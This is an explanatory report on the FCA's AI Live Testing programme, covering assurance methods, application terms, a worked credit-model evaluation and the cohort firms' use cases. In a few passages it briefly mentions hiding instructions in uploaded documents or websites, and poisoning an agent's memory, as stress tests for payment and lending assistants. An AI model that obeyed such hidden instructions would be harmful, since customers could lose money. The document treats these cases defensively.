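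Cora handled 12.9 million conversations with retail customers in 2025. At that volume, an AI feature that gave a harmful answer in one of every thousand conversations would do so about 12,900 times a year, which helps to explain why a bank might move slowly.

### Faculty, Advai and the work of assurance

Two British AI companies helped the FCA to set up and run the programme. Faculty was involved before the public consultation. It says in *FCA to pilot 'AI Live Testing' initiative* that it helped to develop the concept and inform the design, drawing on its experience of evaluating models for the UK government and for AI developers such as OpenAI. It does not specify which features it suggested.

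Advai, the FCA's technical partner, provides expertise in AI assurance. Like NatWest, it had answered the 2025 consultation.

Assurance means gathering evidence about whether a system does what it should, and when it fails. Suppose a lender wants to launch an assistant for borrowers who are behind on their payments. The testers would first agree with the lender on what a good result is, such as an affordable repayment plan, and which mistakes would do the most harm. They would then run the assistant on many realistic cases and compare its answers with those of experienced staff.

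Average results can hide serious problems, so the testers would also compare groups of customers. If the assistant answers correctly for only 70% of the one in ten borrowers who write in poor English, but for 98% of the rest, its overall score is still about 95%. A lender that looked only at the overall score might launch the assistant without noticing how badly it served that group.

Testers also try to make the system fail. They might enter contradictory facts about a borrower's income, hide an instruction to cancel the debt inside an uploaded document, or simulate a sudden rise in unemployment. Respondents to the FCA's 2025 consultation expressed considerable support for such stress tests and warned that criminals might exploit weaknesses the tests had missed.

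For that reason, assurance continues after launch. The lender would need to watch for drift and plan for outages, since someone about to miss a payment cannot wait several days for the software to come back. Respondents wanted AI Live Testing to treat assurance as something firms demonstrate through a system's behaviour under stress, not only through documents.

Advai (2025) announced its role on 17 November, about two weeks before the FCA named the firms. It said it would study how firms develop, test and deploy AI, identify which assurance methods work and where firms struggle, and help define good practice. This work is broader than checking seven applications, and it gives the FCA technical evidence from outside the firms, which have an interest in presenting their products well.

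Advai's announcement contains no test results or detailed methods. The FCA drew on AI Live Testing, among other sources, for its October 2026 guidance.

### Is the programme the first of its kind?

The FCA called AI Live Testing "the first of its kind in the financial sector" when it named the cohort. The same sentence also describes help for firms ready to use AI "in UK financial markets". If that phrase limits the claim to the UK, an earlier scheme abroad would not contradict it. In *FCA opens controlled environment for live AI testing*, Recamara made the narrower claim that the programme was the first of its kind in UK financial services.

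Advai went further, saying that the programme "is believed to be" the first such effort globally in the sector. It did not say who believed this or which other schemes they had considered. The FCA's announcement does not compare the programme with schemes in other countries.

Financial regulators elsewhere had already set up schemes for firms to test AI. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, for example, opened a sandbox for banks' generative AI in 2024. A claim that the FCA's programme was the first in the world therefore needs a more specific basis, most plausibly its use of real customers. The trade association techUK emphasises this in *FCA opens second cohort applications for AI live testing* (2026), describing the programme as aimed at firms "ready to deploy systems with real users". The FCA has not published a comparison showing that no earlier scheme abroad had supported tests on real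 customers, so the claim remains unproven.

Even within the first cohort, firms differed in how close they were to real customers. Homeprotect was already using Holmes on live claims, while NatWest had still not put its agentic system into live use by May 2026. "Live testing" is the stage the FCA wants firms to reach, and a firm can spend months in the programme before reaching it.

Some evidence suggests that British banks are unusually willing to put AI agents in front of customers. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks led European rivals in trials of customer-facing agents, while American banks such as JPMorgan were using agentic AI for back-office work. The article attributed the British lead over Europe partly to the FCA's testing schemes. But the first cohort had been at work for less than three months when the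 article appeared on 17 December 2025, so AI Live Testing itself can have contributed little by then.

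## How firms are chosen and tested under the 2026 terms

The second cohort applied under revised terms of reference that the FCA issued in January 2026. The terms set out who may apply, how the FCA chooses among applicants, and how each firm then works out with the FCA what to test. They do not include a standard test for all firms.

An example from the FCA's April 2025 proposal helps illustrate the process. A lender has built or bought a model that predicts credit risk, and it hopes to lend to more customers without significantly increasing its losses. The FCA listed questions and possible safeguards for this lender but gave no figures, so all the lender's numbers here are invented.

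### The application window

Applications opened on 19 January 2026 and were due to close on 2 March, but the FCA later extended the deadline to 24 March. On its page for applicants, it labelled the change "Timelines extended" and gave no reason. It also moved its decisions from late March to early April, with testing due to start in late April.

The pilot as a whole also became longer. The original terms allowed about 12 months, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA applications for AI Live Testing are now open* (2025). The January 2026 terms allow 12 to 15 months, and the pilot runs for the full 15, from October 2025 to December 2026.

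Under the terms, a firm's testing lasts until there is enough monitoring data for "a comprehensive view of the risks and benefits", which the FCA expects to take about six months. Every firm must also finish in time for the evaluation report, and these two conditions can conflict. A firm with a customer-service assistant can collect thousands of answers in a week, but a lender must wait months to learn who repays. The second cohort has about eight months, from late April to the end of December. If the lender wants to follow every borrower for six months, it must make its last loan by the end of June, which leaves about two months for preparation and lending.

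### Who can apply

Under the terms, an applicant has to meet five criteria:

- The firm offers financial products and services of its own, or supplies AI models that play a material part in the sector.
- It actively uses AI in the particular use case it puts forward.
- The use case is material and relevant to financial services. The FCA may reject tools for IT, operations, sales, marketing, human resources or legal work.
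- The firm has a well-developed proof of concept and has started considering how to test it before launch.
- The use case is likely to further at least one of the FCA's operational objectives and could contribute to UK economic growth.

If the use involves a regulated activity, the FCA also expects the firm to already hold the necessary permissions. A lender needs permission to lend before it applies, and a place in the programme does not grant that permission. A software company that sells credit models can apply too, since the criteria cover suppliers.

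The FCA lists seven signs that a proof of concept is mature enough for the live market. A lender might meet them as follows.

| What the FCA looks for | What the lender might show |
|---|---|
| A proof of concept that the firm has already developed | A model that scores loan applications |
| Plans to deploy it in the next few months | A launch date and staff assigned to the project |
| AI-specific risks that the firm has identified | A list that includes unfair refusals and unreliable credit data |
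| Some pre-deployment testing | The model's predictions for past loans, compared with what borrowers repaid |
| The ability to show how it would test the model live against clearly defined risks | A plan to limit the number of loans and count the defaults |
| The ability to show that AI governance principles influenced development | A record of the risk committee rejecting a doubtful source of data |
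| Willingness to work openly with the FCA and Advai and share findings | A commitment to report poor results as well as good ones |

### From "effective" testing to "some"

The requirement for prior testing has weakened. In April 2025 the FCA proposed requiring applicants to demonstrate "effective pre-deployment testing prior to applying". The 2026 terms require "some pre-deployment testing" and do not explain the difference.

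One possible reason is that there was no agreed measure of "effective". Respondents to the 2025 consultation had told the FCA that they struggled to decide how much testing was enough, and many firms might have failed a requirement to settle this before applying. An applicant can much more easily show that it has done some testing.

Suppose the lender has tested its model on past loans and found that it predicts defaults well overall, but has never compared its results for different groups of customers. The FCA could have rejected the lender under the 2025 wording because its testing had missed an important risk. Under the 2026 wording, the lender can enter and the FCA and Advai can help it design that comparison. The change may open the programme to smaller firms that cannot afford extensive validation. It also lets the FCA see where firms struggle with testing, which it would miss if it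 admitted only firms that had already solved the problem.

The disadvantage is that more now depends on the checks inside the programme. A firm that has done less testing before applying has more to do before it can safely deal with customers, and the end-of-year deadline is fixed. If it discovers a serious gap in July, it may have to either shorten its live test or skip it.

The change in wording may have had little practical effect. The FCA still considers technical maturity when it selects firms, and it can turn down an applicant whose testing seems inadequate.

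### How the panel chooses

A panel of staff from different parts of the FCA makes the decision. It first checks the application against the criteria, but meeting them all does not guarantee a place. The panel then considers:

- whether the cohort broadly represents financial markets and includes both smaller and larger firms
- how innovative the use is compared with current market practice
- its potential impact and benefits for UK consumers and markets
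- whether the proposed testing is feasible and the necessary resources are available
- any competition concerns

The FCA has published no weights for these factors. The panel is putting together a varied group, so its choices do not rank the applicants. It might reject an excellent credit model because the cohort already has two lenders, and accept a less polished tool from an investment manager. Its decisions therefore do not establish that a rejected application was unsafe or that an accepted one was the best of its kind.

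The preference for innovation means the regulator can learn more, but it also makes it harder to know what could go wrong, because new kinds of application have fewer precedents. A credit model similar to ones that other lenders already use would be easier to assess, since there would be past results to compare it with.

Competition law limits what participants can learn from one another. The 2025 proposal notes that firms cannot share competitively sensitive information, which for a lender would probably include the score at which its model refuses an applicant. Two lenders working on the same problem in the same cohort might therefore be unable to compare these scores, and would have to learn general lessons through the FCA.

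### Discovery

The testing process has three phases. In the first, discovery, the firm explains its AI system before anyone tests it, including the people and controls around the model. It describes the intended outcome, governance and oversight, technical design, and approach to testing, as well as operational resilience, security and outsourcing. Where relevant, the firm also discusses effects on consumers, markets and the wider financial system.

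The firm works with specialists in its area of regulation and in AI testing. The FCA considers what the risks could mean under its rules. According to *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), the FCA's notice inviting bids for the technical partner's contract, the partner helps identify the system's main risks and explore ways to evaluate the particular use. By the end of discovery, the firm and the FCA should share an understanding of those risks and of the safeguards for the live test.

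Towers and Henrike Mueller, who manages the FCA's AI strategy, argue that before a firm considers bias or accuracy, it has to know what it wants the system to achieve, now and over time, and how much remaining risk it will accept. The lender has to decide how much risk to accept because some borrowers will default under any model. Suppose 2% of its borrowers currently default within six months, and it is willing to accept the same rate from the new model.

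The FCA's example suggests several further risks to discuss. The model might unfairly deny credit to certain demographic groups, small businesses or start-ups. The outside data it relies on, such as credit records, might be wrong. The model might also be procyclical, cutting lending so sharply in a downturn that it makes the downturn worse. A test lasting a few months in a stable economy would not reveal this, so the lender would need to run the model on data from a past recession.

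Discovery may also reveal a legal question. For instance, if the lender cannot fully explain why the model refuses someone, it may want to know what to tell that person. It is better to raise this before a customer asks.

### Framework validation

The framework validation phase validates the firm's testing plan rather than the model. The firm sets out how it will test the system before and after launch. The FCA and Advai help to assess whether the proposed methods, safeguards and monitoring deal with the risks identified during discovery, and whether the firm can carry out the plan in the time available.

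The lender might measure the model's accuracy in many ways and still miss an important risk, such as the model refusing too many people from one group. In its example, the FCA proposes comparing approval rates, interest rates and loan terms across demographic groups and regions. It also suggests limiting the number of loans during the test or adding more human oversight.

Suppose the lender will make at most 2,000 loans. At a default rate of 2%, it expects about 40 defaults in six months. It commits to stopping the test if defaults reach 55.

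The limit is well above 40 because the number of defaults would vary by chance even if the model worked exactly as intended. If each loan has a 2% chance of default, independently of the others, the total has a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3

The total would fall between roughly 28 and 52 in about 95% of such tests. A lender that stopped at 41 would abandon a sound model nearly half the time, compared with a little over 1% of the time if it stopped at 55.

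A high limit also makes a bad model more likely to pass. If the true default rate were 3%, the lender would expect 60 defaults but would still see fewer than 55 in about a quarter of tests. Lowering the limit would catch more bad models but also stop more good ones. The lender's managers need to weigh the harm each mistake would do and be able to defend their choice of limit to the FCA.

The lender also plans to track approvals and defaults separately for two demographic groups, A and B, because poor results for one group could go unnoticed in the total.

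The plan must also specify what people will do. The lender could let the model decide clear cases and send borderline ones to an experienced member of staff. Reviewers can get used to agreeing with the model, so the lender should also give them a sample of refused applications without showing the model's decision. If they would have approved many of these applicants, that is an early sign that the model may be too strict.

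The FCA's example calls for clear "stop button" procedures for when risks or issues emerge. The button may be a switch in the lender's software, but the procedure around it is more important. The lender needs to name the people who may use it, list the events that require it, and decide what happens to applicants awaiting a decision. The lender might score them with the old method or pass them to staff.

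The limit of 55 defaults is a poor trigger on its own. Lenders normally record a default only after several missed payments, so the lender may have made all 2,000 loans before the count reaches 55. Stopping then would protect future applicants but would not help people who had already borrowed more than they could afford. The lender also needs faster warnings, such as a rise in missed first payments or a sudden fall in one group's approval rate.

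### Live testing and joint evaluation

In the last phase, the firm itself tests the system by running it in the live market and monitoring it against the risks and measures from framework validation. The FCA may ask for monitoring information, and the findings go through a joint evaluation with technical support from Advai.

Six months after making its loans, the lender has these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
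|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Approved | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Defaults | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Default rate | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The overall result is reassuring. There were 36 defaults, slightly fewer than the 40 the lender expected and well below the limit of 55. The difference from 40 is small enough to be due to chance, so the lender should not claim that the model has reduced defaults.

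The lender approved 50% of applicants from group B and 60% from group A, so an applicant from B was about five-sixths (0.83) as likely to get a loan. With this many applicants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. At A's approval rate, another 160 applicants from B would have received loans.

An approval ratio of 0.83 does not prove the model is unfair. Applicants from B might have lower incomes on average or more existing debt, and a lender has good reason to consider both. The FCA's terms do not set a minimum approval ratio, so the lender cannot determine whether the model is fair by comparing 0.83 with an official figure.

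The default rates seem to offer a way to tell whether the model treated both groups alike. If it did, one might expect the people it approved in each group to be about equally risky, but 1.5% of B's borrowers defaulted, compared with 2.0% of A's. The model might have set a stricter bar for B, turning away applicants who were no riskier than people it approved in A. B's lower default rate would then be a sign that too few of its members got loans.

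One problem with this argument is that the default rates come from a smaller sample, so they are much less certain than the approval rates. Group B received 40% of the loans, so it would be expected to have about 14 of the 36 defaults if group made no difference to the risk of default. It had 12, and chance alone would give it 12 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The gap between the two default rates is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 1.7. The results are compatible with a higher default rate in A, no difference, or a slightly higher rate in B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual significance level, the lender would need nearly 11,000 loans in each group. That total is about eleven times the cap that the test sets to protect customers.

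A much larger test would not solve the other problem, which is that a group's average default rate depends on everyone the model approved, not just the people near the cutoff. If the model refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 5%, both groups face the same cutoff. But if most of B's successful applicants have a risk near 1%, and A's are spread evenly up to 5%, B will still have a lower default rate.

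A better test would compare borrowers whom the model only just accepted. But if there were 200 of them and 4% defaulted, the lender would have only eight defaults across the two groups, too few to show anything. The lender also cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The lender could ask staff to reconsider refused applications from both groups, without telling them the applicant's group or the model's decision. If staff would have approved many more applicants from B than from A, that would suggest the model applies a stricter standard to B. This check is imperfect, because staff may share the prejudices of earlier lending decisions. The lender can also find past borrowers whom the new model would have refused and see how many of them repaid.

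A sensible joint evaluation would therefore treat the findings separately. The lender has strong evidence of a gap in approvals but does not yet know the cause, and it has no evidence that defaults have risen. It might continue with a limited number of loans while staff investigate the refusals, or change the model and test it again.

A firm that changes the model during the test has to keep each version's results separate. The FCA's example suggests that firms could develop an audit history of version changes. If a supplier had updated the model halfway through this test, some of the 36 defaults would belong to the old version and some to the new one, so the total would not describe either version.

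### Regulatory comfort in practice

During this work the lender may ask the FCA how its rules apply. Under the terms, the FCA offers "regulatory steers and support". Where appropriate, it may also give individual guidance on how it thinks a rule applies in the lender's circumstances, grant a waiver releasing the lender from a rule, or modify what a rule requires of it.

The lender could seek individual guidance on what to tell refused applicants. It might propose to give each person the main factors behind the decision, without describing the model's full workings, and ask whether this meets the FCA's communication requirements. An answer before launch could save it from rewriting thousands of letters. If the difficulty came from a detailed FCA rule that assumed a human had made the decision, the lender could ask for a modification instead.

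The FCA can offer this comfort only for its own requirements and cannot release the lender from data protection or equality law. The FCA might therefore accept the lender's explanations while a customer still had grounds to challenge the decision under another law.

Comfort from the FCA can also give participants an advantage. A lender in the programme might get an answer that its competitors lack, although the same rule applies to them all. If an issue affects a whole market or sector, the FCA may clarify its general approach. It drew on AI Live Testing for the guidance it published in October 2026. Until the FCA clarifies an issue, the benefit of an individual answer goes mostly to the firm that asked.

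### What Advai sees

Everything a firm gives the FCA for AI Live Testing, including its application, also goes to Advai. A rejected applicant will therefore have shown its plans to a private company without receiving any help. A lender would have to consider this before describing a model it hoped would give it an advantage over other lenders.

As a precaution, Advai's staff on the programme have signed confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops with FCA email addresses and systems. The tender notice also records that the FCA had prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest. The agreements and FCA equipment make it harder for documents to leave the regulator's systems, but staff can still remember what they learn about how firms test AI, and part of Advai's job is to turn such knowledge into general lessons for the industry.

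The notice also gives the FCA's estimate of the contract's value, £375,000 before VAT, which suggests how much technical help a firm can expect. Spread over the fifteen places in the two cohorts, that is £25,000 each, enough for 25 days of work at an assumed rate of £1,000 a day. The actual figure would be lower because the contract also covers publications and research. Advai can help the lender find weaknesses in its plan, but it could hardly run the whole test on that budget.

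In a July 2025 notice, published before it lengthened the pilot, the FCA expected Advai's contract to end on 12 June 2026, with an option to extend it to 11 September. The second cohort is due to continue testing until December, so keeping Advai until the end would require a longer arrangement than the one advertised.

### No approval, and no guaranteed place

A firm that completes all three phases does not receive a certificate or the FCA's approval. Towers and Mueller wrote in 2025 that they did not believe approving or certifying AI models was within the FCA's remit. The lender could truthfully tell customers that it had taken part, but not that the FCA had found its credit decisions fair.

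Towers and Mueller also wrote that AI Live Testing "isn't an enforcement or supervisory function" and is entirely voluntary. This describes the programme's purpose but does not give firms the safe harbour that a few requested in 2025. The lender must follow the FCA's rules throughout the test unless the FCA has waived or changed them.

The FCA can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time. Under the terms, a firm's place could be at risk if its use case changes materially or turns out to be immature, or if the work fails to progress. The lender might make a material change if it decided halfway through to use its model for mortgages as well as personal loans. The risks, the sums involved and the time needed to observe defaults would all differ, so the earlier plan would no longer fit. The FCA says such a change would need discussion, so removal is not automatic.

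The lender would not have to switch off its model just because it lost its place in the programme. It did not need the programme's permission to launch, and the terms do not require a firm that leaves to withdraw its AI application from the market. The lender would lose the FCA's and Advai's support, but it would still be responsible for its customers and for deciding when to switch off the model. If it kept using a model that was harming people, the FCA would have to use its ordinary powers to intervene.

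## What the eight firms are testing

The tests of at least three of the eight firms in the second cohort are publicly known. Scottish Widows will test AI-enabled targeted support, according to Reuters' *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* (2026). GoCardless and Coadjute have announced the subjects of their tests.

| Firm | Use | Who made the link public |
|---|---|---|
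| Scottish Widows | Targeted support for investments | Reuters |
| GoCardless | Payments between bank accounts that AI agents start | GoCardless |
| Coadjute | Money-laundering checks in property sales | Coadjute |
| Experian | No confirmed link, though credit score insights would fit | – |
| Aereve, Barclays, Palindrome, UBS | No confirmed link | – |

The FCA's list of five uses does not establish what the five firms whose tests are unknown are working on. The three known tests leave two uses on the list, credit score insights and "know your customer" (KYC) checks, but the FCA did not present the list as complete, and several firms may share a use. Coadjute's product checks people's identities as well as their money, so it may account for the KYC checks. Reuters first reported that all eight firms were testing targeted support, then corrected its story.

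### Targeted support at Scottish Widows

The FCA wants targeted support, a new regulated activity, to help the growing number of people who cannot afford or find a financial adviser. L&G, a pensions company outside the cohort, gained FCA approval to offer it and chose to start with workplace pension savers who hold everything in cash (L&G, 2026). Inflation can erode these savings over the decades before retirement.

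A saver in that position could receive three kinds of help, which differ in how much they depend on the individual. The wording here is invented.

| Service | What the saver might read |
|---|---|
| Guidance | "Over long periods, cash has usually grown more slowly than shares." |
| Targeted support | "For people more than 20 years from retirement with all their pension in cash, we suggest looking at this mixed fund." |
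| Personal advice | "Given your income, your mortgage and your plan to retire at 58, you should move 70% of your pension into this fund." |

To provide targeted support, a firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics and decides what to suggest to them. It must then identify who belongs to the group and exclude anyone for whom the suggestion would be wrong. AI could sort customers into groups, put the suggestion into plain words or answer questions about it. Reuters does not report which of these tasks Scottish Widows is using AI for, and the FCA has not said whether this test continues the company's work in the first cohort.

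The company has another AI tool that is easy to confuse with the one in this test. On the day the FCA named the cohort, Lloyds told Reuters that Scottish Widows was piloting an investment guidance tool with a small group of customers. Chira Barua, the chief executive of Scottish Widows, compared it to a satnav, which helps people find a route but leaves the driving to them. The tool appears to be InvestAI, a conversational feature of the Scottish Widows app. Reuters reported the guidance pilot separately from the FCA test.

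Hassall-Marlow (2026), a Scottish Widows manager, reports in the sponsored article *How AI is becoming a pensions powerhouse* that 92% of users feel very positive about InvestAI. This figure measures satisfaction, and a saver can be very satisfied with a wrong answer, particularly if its consequences are 20 years away.

The way customers use InvestAI hints at the main difficulty with targeted support. Hassall-Marlow writes that many customers ask it planning questions, and that it uses customer data where relevant. Suppose a saver receives the suggestion about the mixed fund and replies, "I'm buying a flat next spring. Should I still do this?" An answer that weighs the flat against the pension would be based on that saver's circumstances rather than the group's, so it could amount to personal advice, which has to meet far stricter requirements.

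A language model tends to make that mistake because it normally draws on everything earlier in a conversation. The firm could program the tool to recognise such questions and pass the customer to an adviser. It could also treat the reply as new evidence about which group the customer belongs to, and withdraw the suggestion if it no longer fits.

Customers may find these limits frustrating. *Expert-backed AI earns pension savers' trust* (Herrero-Bullich, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 6,224 adults for Scottish Widows, in which 38% doubted that AI would take their personal circumstances into account when helping with a pension, and 48% worried that it might give wrong or unsuitable advice. Herrero-Bullich is Scottish Widows' chief customer and digital officer. A tool that stays within targeted support will partly confirm the worry about personal circumstances, because it deliberately leaves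 most of them out.

The test would need to measure how often the software puts people in the wrong group. If it sorted 40,000 savers and got 1% wrong, 400 people would receive a suggestion meant for someone else. The harm would depend partly on how soon they needed the money. A 30-year-old who moves into the wrong mixed fund has decades to correct the mistake, but a 64-year-old who was about to withdraw the money might not have time to.

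Reviewers would also have to read a sample of conversations and count how often the tool gave personal advice, including when testers tried to make it do so. The Consumer Duty gives the firm a further reason to compare results for vulnerable customers with those for other customers. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) found that vulnerable customers were more than three times as likely as others to abandon a banking or payment task because a digital or AI tool did not work for them.

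The firm would have to judge whether each suggestion was reasonable when the customer received it. Investment returns would be a poor measure because the cohort has only about eight months, and a sensible suggestion for someone retiring in 2050 could easily lose money between April and December.

### Credit score insights

Experian is the only credit reference agency in the cohort, so it is probably the firm testing what the FCA calls "credit score insights for consumers", though neither the FCA's announcement nor Experian's product announcements confirm this. Experian's other AI work shows how such a service can operate.

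On 13 March 2026, less than six weeks before the FCA named the cohort, Experian launched an app inside ChatGPT that let people compare credit scores by postcode, using anonymised data (Experian, 2026). It later upgraded the app so that users who connect an Experian account can see their own score in a secure Experian panel within the chat. Experian designed the panel so that the AI model does not receive the score or use it to write answers.

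This separation protects privacy and stops the model from misquoting the number, but it also limits what the model can explain. If a user types "Why did my score fall last month?", the model can list common reasons but cannot identify which one applies unless the user supplies the details. Experian's panel gives a breakdown of the score, and the company sends people who want more to its app and website. A firm that wanted its model to give fuller answers would have to give it more personal data and accept more risk.

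An assistant can misexplain a credit score even when the score itself is correct. In November 2025, Experian raised the top of its scale from 999 to 1,250 and began to count new information, such as rent payments (Experian, 2025). An assistant that directly compared a customer's old score of 900 with a new score of 1,000 would report an improvement that may not have happened.

The underlying data can also be out of date. UK lenders have traditionally sent information to credit reference agencies in monthly batches, as Wu (2025) notes in a University College London student project with Experian. Someone who clears a credit card early in the month may still see the debt weeks later, along with advice to pay it off. Some credit files are also missing information. The FCA, which consulted until 1 May 2026 on closing these gaps, warns that they can make credit harder to get and increase the risk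 of unaffordable lending, errors and fraud.

For a tool like this, the Consumer Duty's requirement for clear and timely communications is the most relevant rule. Data protection law governs how the firm uses the credit file. If the tool also introduced the customer to a lender, the rules on credit broking could apply, and a tester would want to know whether the firm earned more from some suggestions than from others.

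Checking whether the explanations match the file is fairly simple, but it is harder to find out whether the insights help anyone. Suppose the firm randomly assigns 10,000 people to receive AI tips and another 10,000 to go without. Over six months, scores rise by an average of 30 points in the first group and 22 in the second, so the tips account for only about 8 points of the rise. The second group's scores might rise because people often look at their score after a bad month, and many would have recovered anyway.

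A higher score also doesn't guarantee credit, since each lender makes its own decision. The firm would need to track whether users applied for credit they could afford and whether lenders accepted them. With monthly reporting, each credit file would be updated about eight times during the cohort's test period, which is enough to observe a change in repayments but not to learn whether a new five-year loan was a good idea.

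Experian has reason to be careful about errors, because people who trust its app are unlikely to check the app's explanation against their credit report. In its survey of 691 people who use ChatGPT on their phones, 86% said they would trust an Experian app in ChatGPT.

### GoCardless and payments by AI agents

GoCardless wants AI agents to pay directly from customers' bank accounts instead of by card. It joined the programme to develop a "trusted and secure method" of doing so, according to *AI agents are about to become your customers* (Radcliff, 2026), an article on the company's website. GoCardless had already used internal hackathons to demonstrate live payments started by agents. Puckrin, the company's chief product officer, writes in *The race for the default* that GoCardless also wants to involve Pay.UK and Open Banking Limited, which help run Britain's payment and open banking systems.

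GoCardless's central idea is "structured delegation", in which customers limit what an agent may spend and can pause, change or withdraw its permission immediately. The company has not published a detailed design in these articles. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, describes the general methods available, which together suggest how a payment might work. For example, a customer might want an agent to find a new broadband contract for no more than £35 a month.

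1. The customer gives a mandate, which is permission to take payments from a bank account. It could be a Direct Debit, through which a business collects money, or a variable recurring payment (VRP), an open banking arrangement that allows repeated payments within agreed limits.
2. The customer sets the agent's limits: broadband only, £35 a month, one contract, and perhaps a final approval before the agent commits.
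3. The customer proves their identity to the bank using at least two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The agent receives a digital token, valid for a short time and a narrow purpose, as evidence that this has happened. It never holds the PIN.
4. The agent compares offers, chooses one at £32 and sends a payment instruction with the token.
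5. The payment provider checks the token, compares the instruction with the customer's limits and looks for signs of fraud. It asks for the customer's approval if the mandate requires it.
6. The money moves between the bank accounts, and the provider keeps a record of the original request, the agent's instruction and the payment.
7. The customer withdraws permission when the job is finished or something looks wrong. The provider cancels the token and refuses later instructions.

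The provider should check payments against the limits with ordinary software, outside the AI model. A model told never to spend more than £35 may still misread a price or follow a hidden command on a website. A simple program will reject any payment above £35, whatever mistake the agent has made. The limits also have to cover totals. With a cap of £50 on each payment but no monthly cap, a faulty agent could spend £1,000 in 20 payments.

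GoCardless argues that bank payments suit AI agents better than cards, which it says the industry built for people to swipe. It has a commercial interest in this argument, because card companies such as Visa and Mastercard are building competing agentic products. The contrast is also weaker than GoCardless suggests. Freshfields reports that card networks have announced single-purpose tokens on which consumers can set spending and usage controls. Direct Debit normally lets a business change the amount after giving notice, so additional software would have to enforce the customer's cap. Variable recurring payments (VRPs) have built-in limits and fit the company's description better.

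Some evidence suggests that customers want such limits. In a GoCardless survey of 300 payers, 61% said they would give an agent some control over their payments if there were safeguards. Even if the sample was random, the margin of error would be between five and six percentage points. More than half said they would require final approval on transactions up to £25. If people want to approve even small purchases, they lose much of the promised convenience. A test should also record how often they approve without reading. Of the merchants in GoCardless's research, 21.7% were willing to run a pilot.

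UK rules require "strong customer authentication", an identity check, when a user starts an electronic payment. Freshfields points out that the rules do not explicitly provide for authentication by anything other than a person, so firms may need guidance from regulators on payments made by AI agents. AI Live Testing is designed to answer questions like this.

Banks also need to change their fraud controls. They often treat a burst of payment requests as a sign that a criminal has taken over an account, but an agent can legitimately produce the same burst in seconds. Blocking every burst would stop the service from working, while exempting agents would give criminals a reason to imitate them. Freshfields suggests that banks consider the customer's original instruction and the agent's identity and history before deciding whether to block the requests.

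Nobody has settled who pays for an agent's mistake, and the answer may depend on the kind of mistake. If the broadband agent spends £60 despite the £35 limit, the customer has a good argument that the payment was unauthorised, and UK law generally requires payment providers to refund unauthorised payments. If the agent spends £34 on a package without the landline the customer needs, the payment was within the limits, so the customer may have to pursue the broadband company or the agent's developer, and may have no contract with the developer that covers the loss.

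A criminal could also trick the agent into paying a fake broadband company. Freshfields looks to the rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a victim is deceived into sending money. The sending provider must reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and the receiving provider then covers half the cost. If regulators applied the same approach to agents, payment companies could face large bills, because one successful trick might quickly work on thousands of agents. Freshfields therefore suggests that payment companies and developers agree in advance how to share losses.

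Freshfields leaves open whether the Consumer Duty requires a bank to accommodate customers who want to pay through agents, but notes that protecting customers could sometimes mean restricting agents' access altogether. In October 2026 Rusu said the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI developers on how to establish an agent's identity, authority and accountability, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026).

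GoCardless would need to count payments that broke a limit, of which there should be none, and payments that stayed within the limits but were not what the customer wanted. It would also need to measure how many legitimate payments its fraud checks blocked and how often testers could manipulate the agent through false information in its memory or hidden text on a website. The best measure of revocation is the time between the customer's instruction to stop and the last payment. If a faulty agent makes two payments a second and revocation takes 30 seconds, 60 payments go through after the customer's instruction.

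### Coadjute's money-laundering checks

Criminals buy property partly because one purchase can turn a large amount of illegal money into a respectable asset. Conveyancers, the lawyers who handle property sales, therefore have to check their clients and the money. Coadjute sells them a service that combines AI with human compliance staff. Insurance Edge's *Coadjute Joins FCA AI Live Testing Sandbox* reports that the service verifies identities, analyses where money came from, checks riskier clients in more detail and keeps records for auditors.

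Lloyds, NatWest and Nationwide are investors in Coadjute, so Coadjute has financial links to a firm in each of the programme's cohorts. Coadjute's announcement describes the whole platform and does not say which parts are being tested. The platform's digital assistant, Clara, guides buyers and sellers through the checks and is meant to make their information more complete.

"Source of funds" means the origin of the money in a particular purchase, and "source of wealth" means the origin of the client's overall wealth. Suppose a nurse is buying a flat with an £80,000 deposit, made up of £30,000 in savings and a £50,000 gift from an aunt. Software could match the savings to years of salary payments in the nurse's bank statements. It would then flag the £50,000, which arrived in a single transfer, and request a letter from the aunt and evidence of how she got the money. The explanation would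 be easy to confirm if the aunt had recently sold a house, but a person should look more closely if she had deposited cash shortly before making the gift.

The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require these checks, and a conveyancer who buys software remains responsible for them. Using AI adds the risk that the software accepts a forged bank statement, or treats family gifts as suspicious and so repeatedly delays buyers from communities where relatives commonly help with a deposit. UK law also makes it an offence to tip off a client about a report of suspected money laundering if this is likely to harm an investigation, so Clara would need limits on how it explains a sudden request for more documents.

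False alarms matter a great deal because laundering is rare. In this invented example, a tool screens 100,000 sales, and one in 1,000 involves laundering. It detects 90% of the laundering cases and wrongly flags 2% of the honest sales.

| | Laundering | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts are correct, so a conveyancer who treated every flagged client as a criminal would be wrong about 96% of the time. The tool is still useful, because a flagged sale is 43 times as likely to involve laundering as a sale picked at random. If each alert takes two hours to review, staff will spend about 46 hours for every real case they find.

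Better detection would hardly change this. If the tool caught all 100 laundering cases but had the same rate of false alarms, fewer than 5% of its alerts would be correct. If it kept the 90% detection rate but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest sales, about 15% of its alerts would be correct, and roughly 1,500 fewer honest buyers would face a delay.

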